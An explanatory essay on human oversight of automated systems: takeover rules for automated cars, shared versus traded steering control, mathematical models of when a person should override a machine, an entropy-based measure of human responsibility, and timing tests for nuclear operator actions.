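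Binary rules also make it easier to decide who was responsible. Regulation 157 requires cars to record their interactions with the driver, so investigators can establish whether the system was active and when it issued a takeover request. Suppose instead that the law based a driver's share of the blame on a readiness score, and that the score was 2.9 out of 5 just before a crash. The manufacturer would argue that a driver with that score could have prevented the crash, and the driver would disagree.

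FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* makes a similar case on behalf of motoring clubs, arguing that responsibility must not pass to the user while an automated system is driving, and that the fallback user's role should be transparent and the same across regulatory frameworks. That seems right as a rule about blame, because a person allowed to watch a film should be able to know in advance what they will be held responsible for.

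The objection is that any threshold will misclassify some drivers. A driver who is awake but sits very still may be classed as unavailable, and one who dozes in short bursts may be classed as available. Under Regulation 157, the first mistake has minor consequences, because the driver gets a warning and can end it by moving. If a takeover request follows, the driver normally has at least 10 seconds to take control before the car starts to stop. The second mistake is more serious, but the car can still stop itself. The same crude test would be much more dangerous in a supervised car, where the driver may be the only protection against a crash.

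Misclassifying a driver is harder to defend when the threshold determines who is guilty. A driver woken from deep sleep may grip the wheel and look at the road within ten seconds, and so pass the attentiveness test. Yet in the experiment by Tomzig and colleagues, even 30 seconds was too little for people woken from deeper sleep to drive as well as usual. The law treats such a person as fully the driver again, although they have not fully recovered from sleep. Even when correctly applied, a clear rule might therefore punish someone for failing to do what they couldn't.

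The law could reduce this unfairness and still keep a strict cutoff by varying the time that a person has to respond. *Fallback user* (2023), from BSI, Britain's national standards body, takes a similar approach. It requires the fallback user to be able to intervene "within a time span appropriate for the defined non-driving related activities". A car that permitted only reading might give ten seconds, and one that permitted naps might give several minutes. The person would still either meet the deadline or miss it, but the deadline would depend on what the car had allowed them to do. The manufacturer would then have to build a car that could drive safely for that long without help.

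## Handing back the steering wheel gradually

In a takeover under Regulation 157, the system drives until it turns off, and the person drives from then on. This is traded control, in which either the person or the machine is in control at any moment. But a driver who has just put down a phone may steer badly for several seconds, and the car could keep helping during that time. That would be shared control, in which the person and the machine act on the same control at once, in varying proportions.

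Sheridan and Verplank distinguished shared control from traded control in 1978, and researchers still disagree about which suits cars. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) presents a debate that the three had been holding in front of students for ten years. Abbink argues for shared control, De Winter argues for traded control, and Petermeijer takes a position in between.

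A car can combine traded and shared control. With adaptive cruise control and a lane-keeping system that nudges the wheel, the driver trades control of the speed but shares control of the steering. A system that only gives warnings doesn't share control, because the driver still has to carry out the whole action.

### Blending two commands

The simplest way to share control is to average the two commands. If $u_H$ is the driver's steering command, $u_A$ is the automation's, and $\alpha$ is the driver's weight, the car carries out

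$$u = \alpha u_H + (1-\alpha)u_A, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Traded control allows only the two extremes, $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$. Suppose the driver steers 10° to the left and the automation 2° to the left. Then

$$\alpha = 0.3: \quad 0.3 \times 10^\circ + 0.7 \times 2^\circ = 4.4^\circ$$

$$\alpha = 0.8: \quad 0.8 \times 10^\circ + 0.2 \times 2^\circ = 8.4^\circ$$

The average of two sensible commands is not always sensible. If a box is lying in the lane, the driver may steer 10° to the left while the automation steers 10° to the right. Either command would miss the box, but averaging them with equal weights sends the car straight into it.

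Blending can also hide what the automation is doing. If a computer averages the commands between the steering wheel and the front wheels, the same turn of the wheel produces 4.4° of steering at one moment and 8.4° at another, and the driver cannot feel why. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, argue that mixing inputs this way makes it hard for people to tell when and how to disagree with the automation. They also expect it to weaken people's sense of how the vehicle handles.

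### Sharing the wheel through forces

Abbink and colleagues prefer haptic shared control, in which the driver and a motor both push on the steering wheel, and the wheel's position still directly determines where the car goes. The motor acts like a spring, pulling the wheel towards the angle the automation has calculated. A driver who steers elsewhere feels this pull and can follow or resist it.

Izadi and Ghasemi (2020), in *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms*, model the driver's arms as a spring too. Let $\theta_H$ and $\theta_A$ be the angles that the driver and the automation are aiming for, and $K_H$ and $K_A$ the stiffness of the two springs. If one ignores inertia, damping, gearing and the pull of the road, the wheel settles at the angle $\theta$ where the two torques cancel:

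$$K_H(\theta_H - \theta) + K_A(\theta_A - \theta) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = \frac{K_H\theta_H + K_A\theta_A}{K_H + K_A}.$$

This is the blending formula again, with $\alpha = K_H/(K_H + K_A)$, but the driver can now change the weight by tensing or relaxing their arms. In the earlier example, a driver whose arms are as stiff as the motor's spring gets 6°. The driver gets 8° by tensing to three times that stiffness and 2° by letting go. The driver keeps final control as long as the motor's force stays below what a person can overcome.

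Designers still have to choose the motor's stiffness. High stiffness guides the car accurately but makes the motor hard to overpower when the automation is wrong, while low stiffness makes it easy to overpower but gives little help. Abbink and colleagues describe experiments by Griffiths and Gillespie in which guidance improved lane-following by at least 30%. But when objects blocked the recommended path, drivers hit more of them with guidance than without it.

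A later design from Abbink's laboratory softens the wheel around the angle that leads to the obstacle. Once the driver chooses a side, the motor helps steer that way. In a simulator, drivers with this system crashed less often than drivers without assistance. Izadi and Ghasemi instead have a controller adjust the stiffness continuously. It is designed to keep the wheel close to both intended angles while limiting the torque between driver and motor. They tested it only in computer simulations, with a mathematical model in place of a driver.

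### A takeover in stages

In *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2020) used forces on the steering wheel to return control to the driver in stages. Their car estimates the driver's ability from attention and arm stiffness. A camera system classes attention as high or low. Software estimates arm stiffness, which rises with muscle activity, and values above 2.5 newton-metres per radian count as high.

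| Attention and arm stiffness | Assessed ability | Driver's permitted share |
|---|---|---|
| Both low | Low | 30% |
| One high, one low | Medium | 60% |
| Both high | High | 90%, then 100% once the driver's actual share reaches 90% |

The driver's actual share is the torque the driver applies divided by the torque the automation calculates the car needs, up to the permitted limit. If a bend requires 1 newton-metre and the driver supplies 0.45, the share is 45%.

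The takeover then goes as follows:

1. The car issues a takeover request, and the driver puts down the phone and takes hold of the wheel.
2. While the driver's share is below 60%, a motor on the steering wheel guides the driver, using a prediction of how the driver will respond to the force.
3. Above 60%, the motor makes only small corrections.
4. Throughout, a second motor at the far end of the steering column supplies whatever torque is still missing.
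5. When the driver's share has stayed between 90% and 100% for 1.5 seconds, the automation disengages.

The permitted share rises in steps because it depends on two yes-or-no tests, much like the availability test in Regulation 157. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that such coarse levels may make the transfer less smooth and recommend finer measures of the driver's state.

Twenty-six people tested the system on a closed track. The car drove itself at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) while the participant read news on a phone. In one task the takeover request came in a gentle bend, and in the other as the car was about to change lanes. Each person did both tasks with the staged system and with a simpler baseline, in random order. The car controlled the speed throughout, so participants only had to steer.

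| Mean time from request to stable steering | Baseline | Staged handover | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bend | 8.0 s | 4.4 s | 45% |
| Lane change | 7.9 s | 4.4 s | 44% |

The reductions here follow from the reported means. The paper itself gives 51.25% for the bend, which would require a mean of 3.9 seconds.

In the baseline, the autopilot's torque faded out at 2.5 newton-metres per second once the driver began to steer. At that rate, a torque of 1 newton-metre, about what drivers applied in the bend, disappears in 0.4 seconds. The experiment therefore compares a short fade, rather than an instant switch, with several seconds of active help.

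The result is encouraging, but the measure is biased towards the staged system. Lv and colleagues count a takeover as complete when the driver's share is high and steady, and the guiding torque acts to raise that same share to its permitted level. Guided drivers evidently matched the automation's steering sooner, but the researchers did not test whether they drove better after the guidance stopped.

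The staged system also has a problem with override authority. In the paper's equations, the second motor always brings the total torque to the value that the automation has calculated. Taken literally, this means a driver who wants to follow a different path cannot do so until the takeover is complete. It also helps explain why the car turned more consistently with the staged system, because the automation was still correcting its path. This is fine if the automation is right. Lv and colleagues assume that it can still calculate the correct steering during the takeover, but a car may request a takeover because it can no longer do that.

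The method also needs a bend or a lane change to work. On a straight road the required torque is close to zero, so the driver's share of it becomes meaningless. For straight roads, the researchers suggest instead checking whether the driver is holding the wheel steadily near its centre. They did not test the method in emergencies.

### Takeovers in an emergency

Morales-Alvarez, Certad and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Driving Systems*, tested a gradual handover in a simulator. The 23 participants sat in a car driving itself at 80 km/h when a pile of boxes fell onto the road 100 metres, or about 4.5 seconds, ahead. A takeover request sounded as the boxes fell. In half of the conditions, the steering wheel also pulled gently towards a path around the boxes.

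| Task before the request | Collisions without guidance | Collisions with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 23 | 9 of 23 |
| Naming colours on a phone | 20 of 23 | 6 of 23 |
| Picking screws out of a bag | 18 of 23 | 9 of 23 |
| Typing text backwards on a phone | 15 of 23 | 4 of 23 |

Guidance mostly helped people steer better. It clearly shortened reaction time only after the colour-naming task, from 1.36 to 1.09 seconds.

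The guidance in this experiment always pointed towards a safe path. De Winter argues in the debate that if a car can calculate such a path, it should steer itself. He uses another simulator study, by Bhardwaj and colleagues, in which the car had to swerve around a pedestrian. He assumes 1,000 such emergencies and automation that steers correctly in 99% of them. He expects 10 collisions if the automation steers alone, 55 if it shares control through strong forces, and 228 if the forces are weak. Even automation that was wrong a quarter of the time would crash less often than shared control.

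The comparison is fair for last-second swerves, but when the automation steered alone in that study, the steering wheel was disconnected, so the driver could not override it. The comparison also reveals little about ordinary takeovers, after which the driver has to keep driving. For those, *SAE Level-3 Automation* (2021), a simulator study by the company Cruden and Delft University of Technology, found that haptic shared control improved safety and driver performance compared with traded control. The researchers added that the forces need to adapt to the urgency of the situation and the driver's intentions.

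### Silent failures under traded and shared control

In supervised driving, the car may make a mistake without issuing a request. George, Suryana and colleagues compared the two arrangements in that situation in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (May 2026). Meaningful human control is the principle that an automated system should respond to the reasons of the people concerned, and that at least one person should be answerable for what it does.

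The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, came from the student and research community at Delft. They wore virtual-reality headsets and drove along a two-lane country road at a fixed 50 km/h, overtaking slower traffic while other vehicles approached. They controlled only the steering. Each person drove once manually, then four times with traded control and four times with haptic shared control, in random order. On every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would have hit them if the driver had done nothing.

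Under traded control, the automation stopped steering when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton-metres of torque, and gradually resumed once the driver's torque had stayed below that level for a second. Under shared control, the driver and the automation both kept applying torque to the wheel.

With shared control, drivers reacted to the failure 1.33 standard deviations sooner. Their peak steering torque was 0.57 standard deviations lower, and their minimum time to collision was 0.35 standard deviations longer. George and colleagues found no clear difference in how much the driver and the automation pushed against each other or in how smoothly the car moved.

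The reaction times in the two modes need to be compared with some caution, because the researchers detected a response from opposing torques in one mode and from the automation's loss of authority in the other. This difference doesn't affect the longer time to collision, which matters more for the motorcyclist.

Drivers also rated shared control higher on having sufficient control, understanding the car and working with it, although these comparisons were exploratory. After adjustment for control mode and other measures, slower reactions were associated with a stronger sense of control, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

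Participants complained about both shared and traded control. Some said the wheel pushed against their intentions, which felt as if the car was taking control away from them. Several found it hard to readjust after abrupt takeovers, a problem the researchers associate with traded control. One participant said that knowing the car could finish a manoeuvre without help made it unclear who was responsible, and felt less responsible when shared control seemed to force certain moves.

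George and colleagues deliberately used simple versions of both modes, and their traded control had no warning sounds or takeover requests. A better version of traded control might have narrowed the gap. The researchers present the results as preliminary evidence for their way of measuring meaningful human control, not as a general judgment of the two modes.

### Who is in control?

The participant who found responsibility ambiguous had identified the main objection to intermediate states. A driver can at least learn a simple rule about who is steering when control works like a switch, but with a 60% share it is harder to say what the driver must do or what will happen if they relax their grip.

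This is a form of mode confusion, which Tesla's recall was meant to reduce. Mode confusion can lead to a mode error, an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the current one. De Winter and colleagues mention the *Torrey Canyon* oil spill of 1967, caused partly by a control lever in the wrong position. Such errors are more likely when a system has many modes and can switch between them by itself.

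De Winter argues that haptic shared control is prone to mode confusion because its forces can be too weak to feel. A driver who follows the automation's path closely or grips the wheel loosely gets almost no force from it, so the wheel feels much the same whether the system is on or off. He points out that Volvo's Pilot Assist, which he counts as haptic shared control, needs status lights and has to remind drivers to hold the wheel.

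Abbink replies that continuous forces let drivers feel what the automation is doing and where its limits are. Drivers can also correct it without switching it off, so they have fewer mode changes to track. He cites a simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues in which the automation failed silently just before a curve. Drivers using shared control stayed in their lane, while all those who had left the steering to the automation went off the road. De Winter answers that a complete failure at such a bad moment is rare.

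The evidence on mode confusion is limited on both sides. Accidents like the *Torrey Canyon* involved machines that switch between modes, so they count at least as much against traded control. The curve experiment shows that drivers who keep steering recover better, but not that they knew which mode the car was in. In 2011, Abbink and colleagues themselves described the benefit for noticing automation errors as a still unproven hypothesis. Petermeijer adds that drivers may have their hands on the wheel without paying attention, which is also the weakness of Tesla's torque test.

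Petermeijer describes a test-track study in which the automation steered too close to a parked car. Drivers with traded control took over, which turned the automation off, while drivers with shared control corrected its path but had to push against the wheel. Both kinds of control could be annoying, but drivers preferred shared control.

Petermeijer concludes that traded control suits structured roads where the car can give plenty of warning and bring itself to safety, while shared control suits places where the automation's limits are hard to predict. Abbink similarly accepts that traded control is best once manufacturers take responsibility for the car while the automation is active, but he wants shared control for as long as the driver is to blame when it fails.

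A staged handover falls between these cases, since it lasts only a few seconds and ends with the driver fully responsible. The car can make clear to the driver when that happens. In the experiment by Lv and colleagues, the dashboard displayed "Please take over!" until the handover was complete. The law could treat that same moment as the point where responsibility passes to the driver, even though control of the steering had been shifting gradually until then. Finding the best timing for such a transfer is a task for mathematical models.

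## Mathematical models of an override that may fail

A driver's attempt to take control from the car sometimes fails, perhaps because the controls respond too slowly or the software gives priority to its own command. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) models when such an attempt is worth making. It divides time into short steps and assumes traded control, in which the driver's and the car's commands are never blended. The graded quantity in the model is the chance $p$ that an override succeeds.

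While the machine is in control, each side can act or do nothing, which gives four possibilities.

| Person | Machine | Who controls the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Does nothing | Machine |
| Does nothing | Offers control | Machine |
| Overrides | Does nothing | Person with probability $p$, otherwise machine |
| Overrides | Offers control | Person |

The machine has no equivalent power. When the person is in control, the machine takes over only if both agree.

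The model is adapted from FlipIt, a computer security game in which an attacker and a defender secretly seize a resource from each other. Banik and Hovakimyan instead give the person and the machine the same goal of minimizing one shared total cost. They still call the problem a game, but acknowledge that it amounts to a single planning problem.

### When an override is worth attempting

Three costs determine the best choice. The person's switching cost $h$ covers the effort of redirecting attention and the risk of the transition. The machine's switching cost is $a$. The third, $d$, is the extra future cost of leaving the machine in control instead of the person, and it is negative if the machine would do better.

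| Choice | Cost compared with leaving the machine in control |
|---|---|
| No change | $0$ |
| Override | $h - pd$ |
| Agreed handover | $h + a - d$ |

Offering control to a person who does nothing costs $a$ and changes nothing, so it is never the best choice.

A person who attempts an override pays $h$ whether or not it works, but avoids $d$ only with probability $p$. An agreed handover always works, but also costs $a$. An override is therefore cheaper than no change if $pd > h$, and cheaper than a handover if $(1-p)d < a$. Together, these conditions require

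$$\frac{h}{p} < d < \frac{a}{1-p}.$$

Such a $d$ exists only if the lower limit is below the upper one:

$$\frac{h}{p} < \frac{a}{1-p} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{h}{h+a}.$$

Below this threshold, a unilateral override is never the best choice. If $d$ is small, switching isn't worthwhile, and if $d$ is large, it is better to incur $a$ for a handover that is certain to work.

Suppose $h = 2$ and $a = 1$, which puts the threshold at two-thirds.

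| Extra cost $d$ | No change | Override, $p = 0.8$ | Override, $p = 0.5$ | Agreed handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.2 | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | 0 | −2.8 | −1 | −3 |

At $p = 0.8$, an override is the best choice when $d$ is between 2.5 and 5, and a handover is best when $d$ is above 5. At $p = 0.5$, an override is never the best choice, so the machine should keep control when $d$ is below 3 and hand over when $d$ is above 3.

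The paper's theorem gives a different answer at $p = 0.5$. It allows leaving the machine in control only if $d < h/p$ and $d \le a/(1-p)$, where $a/(1-p) = 2$ in this case. For $d = 2.5$ it prescribes a handover, although that costs 0.5 more than leaving the machine in control. The printed condition is too strict whenever $p$ is below the threshold, and comparing the three costs directly avoids the problem.

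The threshold also assumes that the machine will hand over control by agreement. In Tempe, Uber's software sounded its alert too late for anyone to react, so an agreed handover wasn't available. When a machine doesn't detect that it is failing, a person can only override it or leave it in control. An override is then worth attempting whenever $d$ exceeds $h/p$, however small $p$ is. With $h = 2$ and a success rate of only 10%, it is worth attempting if the loss from leaving the machine in control exceeds 20. A low $p$ is a reason to prefer an agreed handover where possible, but it doesn't by itself rule out overriding a dangerous machine.

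### What the simulations found

In a real task, $d$ changes from step to step because it depends on everything that might happen later. Banik and Hovakimyan calculate it by working backwards from the last step. They focus on systems in which each controller corrects a deviation in proportion to its size, and costs grow with the square of the deviation. If the deviation is a single number, it cancels out of the comparison, so the best choice depends on the step but not on the size of the deviation.

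The first simulation lasts 40 steps. The person reduces the deviation by 9% per step and the machine by 6%, but keeping the person in control costs more. The switching costs are 0.35 for the person and 0.2 for the machine, so the threshold is 0.636, but in the simulation overrides become optimal only from about $p = 0.68$. At $p = 0.65$, for example, an override is best only if $d$ lies between 0.54 and 0.57 (in units of the squared deviation), and none of the simulated values of $d$ fall in that range.

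At $p = 0.9$, an override is optimal at 32 of the 40 steps if the machine is in control when the step begins. The person would usually have control after the first attempt, since nine in ten succeed, and so wouldn't override 32 times. The other eight steps are presumably the last ones, when too little time remains for the benefit of better control to outweigh the penalty for switching.

A second simulation keeps a car in its lane for three seconds at 15 metres per second. Switching control optimally gives a worst-case cost 18.65% lower than leaving the machine in control throughout, but only about 1% lower than leaving the person in control throughout. The simulation also provides little information about overrides, because a unilateral override is never the best choice in it. Here $p$ is 0.6 and the person's switching cost is twice the machine's, so the threshold is two-thirds, as in the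 example above.

A companion paper, *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026), applies the same model to a drone descending to a target altitude. It compares four strategies in 1,000 simulated flights.

| Strategy | Average total cost | Share of time under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Machine always in control | 45.6 | 0% |
| Person always in control | 43.2 | 100% |
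| Person takes over when the deviation is large | 55.3 | 41% |
| Optimal switching | 40.5 | 56% |

Optimal switching had a 6% lower cost than constant human control and an 11% lower cost than constant machine control. The paper's conclusion gives these figures as 35% and 47%, which contradicts its results. A rule that called in the person whenever the drone was far off target did worse than never switching, because it ignored the switching costs. Designers might easily choose such a rule, since it sounds sensible and needs no estimate of $p$.

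The results for overrides are harder to interpret. The paper describes an override as the right choice from early in the flight, but this contradicts its own threshold of 0.6, because $p$ is only 0.3 in the first nine steps. Also, the "person" in all these simulations is just a second controller with different settings.

### Two meanings of one probability

The two papers use the same formulas but define $p$ differently. In *Flip-Team*, $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds once the person has decided to intervene, and it depends on factors such as delays in the controls. In the companion paper, $p$ is the person's propensity to intervene, which depends on trust, workload and the importance of the task. *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025), which presents an earlier version of the model, attributes the uncertainty to human intent.

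The chairlift operator in British Columbia illustrates the difference. The stop button worked, so an attempt would almost certainly have succeeded, but an operator who had forgotten the passengers was very unlikely to make one. A reminder might have helped because the problem was the operator's memory, which a better button wouldn't have fixed. Security auditors use a broader measure than either definition, the intervention probability, which is the chance that a qualified person completes the whole override within the allowed time.

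The definition also affects the mathematics. The cost $h - pd$ includes the full switching cost even when the override fails. That is reasonable for someone who has already dropped other work and reached for the controls, but a person who never intervenes presumably pays nothing. If $p$ is the chance of intervening, and every intervention works, the expected cost is

$$p(h - d).$$

This is negative whenever $d$ exceeds $h$, however small $p$ is. It is also lower than the cost of an agreed handover when $d$ is only slightly above $h$, so the threshold disappears. The companion paper still recommends the threshold to designers as a minimum propensity to intervene. That seems mistaken, unless considering an override costs as much as attempting one.

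Neither paper calibrates $p$ on real operators. *Flip-Team* treats it as known, and the companion paper suggests estimating it from past behaviour:

$$\hat p = \frac{\text{times the person overrode the machine}}{\text{times the machine was in control and did not offer it}}.$$

Suppose the machine kept control without offering it on 80 occasions, and the person overrode it on 20 of them. The estimated probability of an override is 0.25, well below the drone's threshold of 0.6, so under the suggested rule the machine would not rely on this person and might alert them. But if the machine was making a mistake on only those 20 occasions, the person intervened every time it mattered. The estimate depends on the machine's reliability as well as the person's readiness, so even an excellent supervisor will look inattentive if the machine is very reliable. Counting only the occasions when an override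 was needed would be more informative, but someone would have to judge which ones those were.

### Measuring the person's contribution

A person may make no difference to the outcome even when the override always works. Someone who approves everything a machine proposes has the same influence as someone whose stop button is broken. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure that influence. Their model measures only causal responsibility, which is how much the person contributes to the outcome. They distinguish this from role responsibility, which is the set of duties that an organisation assigns to the person.

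It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If $Z$ is the action finally carried out, and $P(z)$ is the probability of each possible action $z$, its entropy in bits is

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z P(z)\log_2 P(z).$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. Let $Y$ stand for everything the machine measured, concluded and recommended. The conditional entropy $H(Z\mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about the action that remains, on average, for someone who knows $Y$. The person's responsibility is the share of the original uncertainty that remains:

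$$\text{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z\mid Y)}{H(Z)}.$$

Suppose a program recommends approving half of all loan applications and rejecting the other half. A clerk makes the final decision and overturns 10% of each kind of recommendation. Half of the final decisions are still approvals, so $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. Once the recommendation is known, the decision matches it with 90% probability, which leaves

$$H(Z\mid Y) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}.$$

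The clerk's responsibility is therefore 47%. Other rates of overturning give the following scores.

| Recommendations overturned | Clerk's responsibility |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 25% | 81% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 100% | 0% |

The last two rows show that the model measures how far a person's decisions vary independently of the machine, not how well the person controls it. A clerk who ignores the program and tosses a coin gets the highest possible score. A clerk who always does the opposite of what the program recommends scores zero, because the recommendation still predicts every decision perfectly.

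### Why the final word can count for little

Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with an operator who can always overrule it. They assume the operator is rational, knows how accurate the machine is, and has some independent information about each object. How well the operator and the machine can each tell targets from non-targets depends on their sensitivity, which is the distance between the average readings for targets and non-targets, measured in standard deviations.

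If the operator and the machine weigh mistakes the same way, the operator's responsibility depends mainly on the ratio of their sensitivities. It drops below 20% when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to zero when the machine is more than three times as sensitive. The operator has the same authority in every case, but a rational operator hardly ever overrides a much more sensitive machine, because most of the overrides would be mistakes.

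When the operator and the machine are equally sensitive, the operator's responsibility is about 40–60% if both are good at the task and 60–80% if both are poor. A poor machine provides little useful information, so the operator relies more on their own judgement, even though it is also weak.

An operator can regain some influence by having different priorities from the machine's designers. For example, the operator may be far more worried about hitting civilians, and so require much stronger evidence before firing. Even if the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, this difference can raise the operator's responsibility from under 10% to 40–50%. The machine is still better at recognising targets, but it acts on weaker evidence than the operator would accept.

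The model also gives the same score to a person in the loop, who must approve each attack, and a person on the loop, who can only abort it. Both receive the same information and make the same choice, and they differ only in whether doing nothing lets the attack go ahead. Douer and Meyer conclude that the distinction is not always as substantial as people think. This holds only if the operator has time to decide, because the model does not account for time. With half a second to respond, an operator on the loop would probably fail to stop an attack, whereas an operator in the loop could prevent it by doing nothing. Saad and Meyer have since extended the model to decisions in which circumstances change over time, in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*.

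A low score can reveal that a person is responsible for preventing harm but has little influence, a situation Gaube and colleagues warn about. Douer and Meyer argue that a low score should lead designers to reconsider the person's role, and perhaps courts to reconsider the person's liability.

A good objection to using the score this way is that it averages over many decisions and ignores how much is at stake in each. If the clerk overturned only one recommendation in 1,000, the score would be about 1%, even if that one decision prevented a disaster. Safety systems often need a person for such rare cases. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) partly addresses this with two measures for a single past event. One measures what the person uniquely added to the information behind the decision, and the other how reasonable the person's action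 was. An investigator could use these after an accident, when the long-run average is of little help.

### Testing the model on people

People aren't perfectly rational, so Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether the model predicts what they do. Sixty students played quality inspectors. Each item appeared as a rectangle. Defective items were taller on average, but their heights overlapped with those of good items. A red or green light showed how an automated system had classified the item, and the student then accepted or rejected it. Accepting a defective item lost the student twice as many points as rejecting a good one.

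The researchers varied how much the heights overlapped, which made the task easy for half the students and hard for the others. Everyone worked with both a weak system, which classified 69% of items correctly, and a strong one, which classified 87% correctly.

| Student's ability | System's ability | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
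| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The model ranked the four groups correctly, and three of its predictions were fairly close. But weak students with a strong system contributed nearly four times as much as predicted, because they overestimated their own ability. This made their decisions worse. Their performance with the system corresponded to a sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone. They would have done better to follow the system's light every time, so a higher responsibility score does not always mean better decisions.

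A second experiment gave 30 weak students two strong systems. One weighed mistakes as the students were supposed to. The other gave far more weight to missed defects, so it caught 99.6% of defects but also flagged 65% of the good items. The model predicted that the students' responsibility would rise from 12% with the matching system to 73% with the overcautious one. Measured responsibility rose from 43% to 85%. This supports the surprising prediction that people should rely less on a sensitive machine if it weighs mistakes differently than they do. The results also confirm that weak students rely too little on a good machine.

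Across both experiments, the predicted and measured averages had an impressive correlation of 0.98. But a correlation can be high even when predictions are far too low, as they were for weak students with a matching strong system. The model seems better at comparing designs than at estimating how much a particular person will contribute.

The students' ratings of their contribution also followed the measured values closely, although the ratings depended most on how good the students thought the system was. In the coding-agent study, by contrast, overseers felt confident while missing defects. One likely reason is that the students learned after every decision whether it was correct, while most supervisors don't get such feedback.

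The way a designer presents the machine's role also affects how much people contribute. *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making* (Saad and Meyer, 2025) reports an experiment in which 400 participants contributed less when they only supervised automation that made the decisions than when it advised them. The original model would treat the two arrangements as equivalent if the person had the same information and the final word in both. Saad and Meyer adapted the model to include this effect, and the adapted version generally matched what participants did.

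People's sense of moral responsibility may work differently from causal responsibility. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment that gave overseers one, two, four or six actions to choose from. The number of actions affected how responsible participants considered the overseer, but the results for two, four and six did not differ significantly. The effect seems to have depended on whether the overseer had a choice at all, as in a binary model.

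## Control rooms: operator action times in nuclear plants and a backlog at Waymo

Nuclear engineers have been estimating the probability that operators fail to intervene for more than forty years. Banik and Hovakimyan's model takes this kind of figure as given. To license a plant, engineers must also decide whether its design may rely on the intervention at all, so they apply both a graded and a binary model to the same operators. At Waymo, remote staff answer questions from driverless taxis, and a backlog can delay their answers. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars requested help at once that even an alert person could answer too late.

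### Credited operator actions

A nuclear plant's safety analysis covers possible accidents, such as a broken steam pipe, and specifies what must happen to keep the reactor safe. Automatic systems do much of this. When the analysis relies on a person to perform a step, such as starting a pump, engineers call that step a credited action. According to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, an American industry standard sets time requirements for crediting these actions and helps engineers decide which actions must be automatic.

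NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2016), a guide for the staff who review licence applications, compares the time an action requires with the time available, which is another name for the time budget. An applicant may use a different method but has to explain why it is acceptable. The recommended process has four stages:

1. **Analysis.** Engineers calculate the time available from how the plant would behave in the accident. They estimate the time required by dividing the action into parts, such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure and checking a valve. They then add a margin for uncertainty.
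2. **Preliminary validation.** A separate group checks the estimate, for example by walking through the action at mock-up controls.
3. **Simulator test.** Every crew, or an agreed number of crews for a new design, performs the action in real time in a simulator of the plant.
4. **Monitoring.** The operator of the plant keeps checking that crews can still do it.

One acceptable margin is the longest time operators would need to recover from any single plausible mistake. If the time available exceeds the time required by less than 30 minutes, NRC staff examine the action more closely, and the applicant should check the estimate by at least two methods.

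The simulator test has two criteria for time. Let $t_i$ be the time that crew $i$ takes, $\bar t$ the average over all crews, $T_R$ the estimated time required, $M$ the margin and $T_A$ the time available. The action passes only if

$$\bar t \le T_R \quad\text{and}\quad t_i + M < T_A \text{ for every crew}.$$

In an invented example, 24 minutes are available, the estimate is 15 minutes and the margin is 8. Four crews take 11, 12, 13 and 18 minutes. Their average of 13.5 minutes meets the first criterion, but the slowest crew fails the second, because 18 plus 8 is 26, more than the 24 available. Every crew finished with at least six minutes to spare, but the applicant must still change the design, and should consider automation if no manual approach works. This test is much stricter than judging drivers by their average takeover time.

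A pass is still weak evidence that failures are rare. If crews really failed 39% of the time, six crews would all succeed about once in 20 tests. It would take about 3,000 runs without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Much of the reassurance comes from the margin, because a crew that finishes early is more convincing than one that only just succeeds.

The simulator must also behave like the plant. An electrical fire at the H.B. Robinson plant in South Carolina in 2010 was harder to handle partly because simulator training had taught the crew to expect the wrong response, according to Boring and Gertman's *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course* (2016). A timed test in the same simulator would presumably not have revealed the problem.

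### Feasible and reliable actions in a fire

During a fire, operators may have to leave the control room and work equipment by hand. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) sets two standards for these actions. An action is feasible if operators can complete it in the time available. It is reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly, under somewhat varying conditions, with a high success rate. A crew that succeeds in one of three attempts has shown that the action is feasible, but not that it is reliable.

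Plants demonstrate these actions with real staff, but under easier conditions than in a fire. The corridor has no smoke, and if the running plant depends on a valve, the operator may only be able to describe turning it. In a real fire, the operator might also encounter a locked door, a stiff handwheel or a faulty radio.

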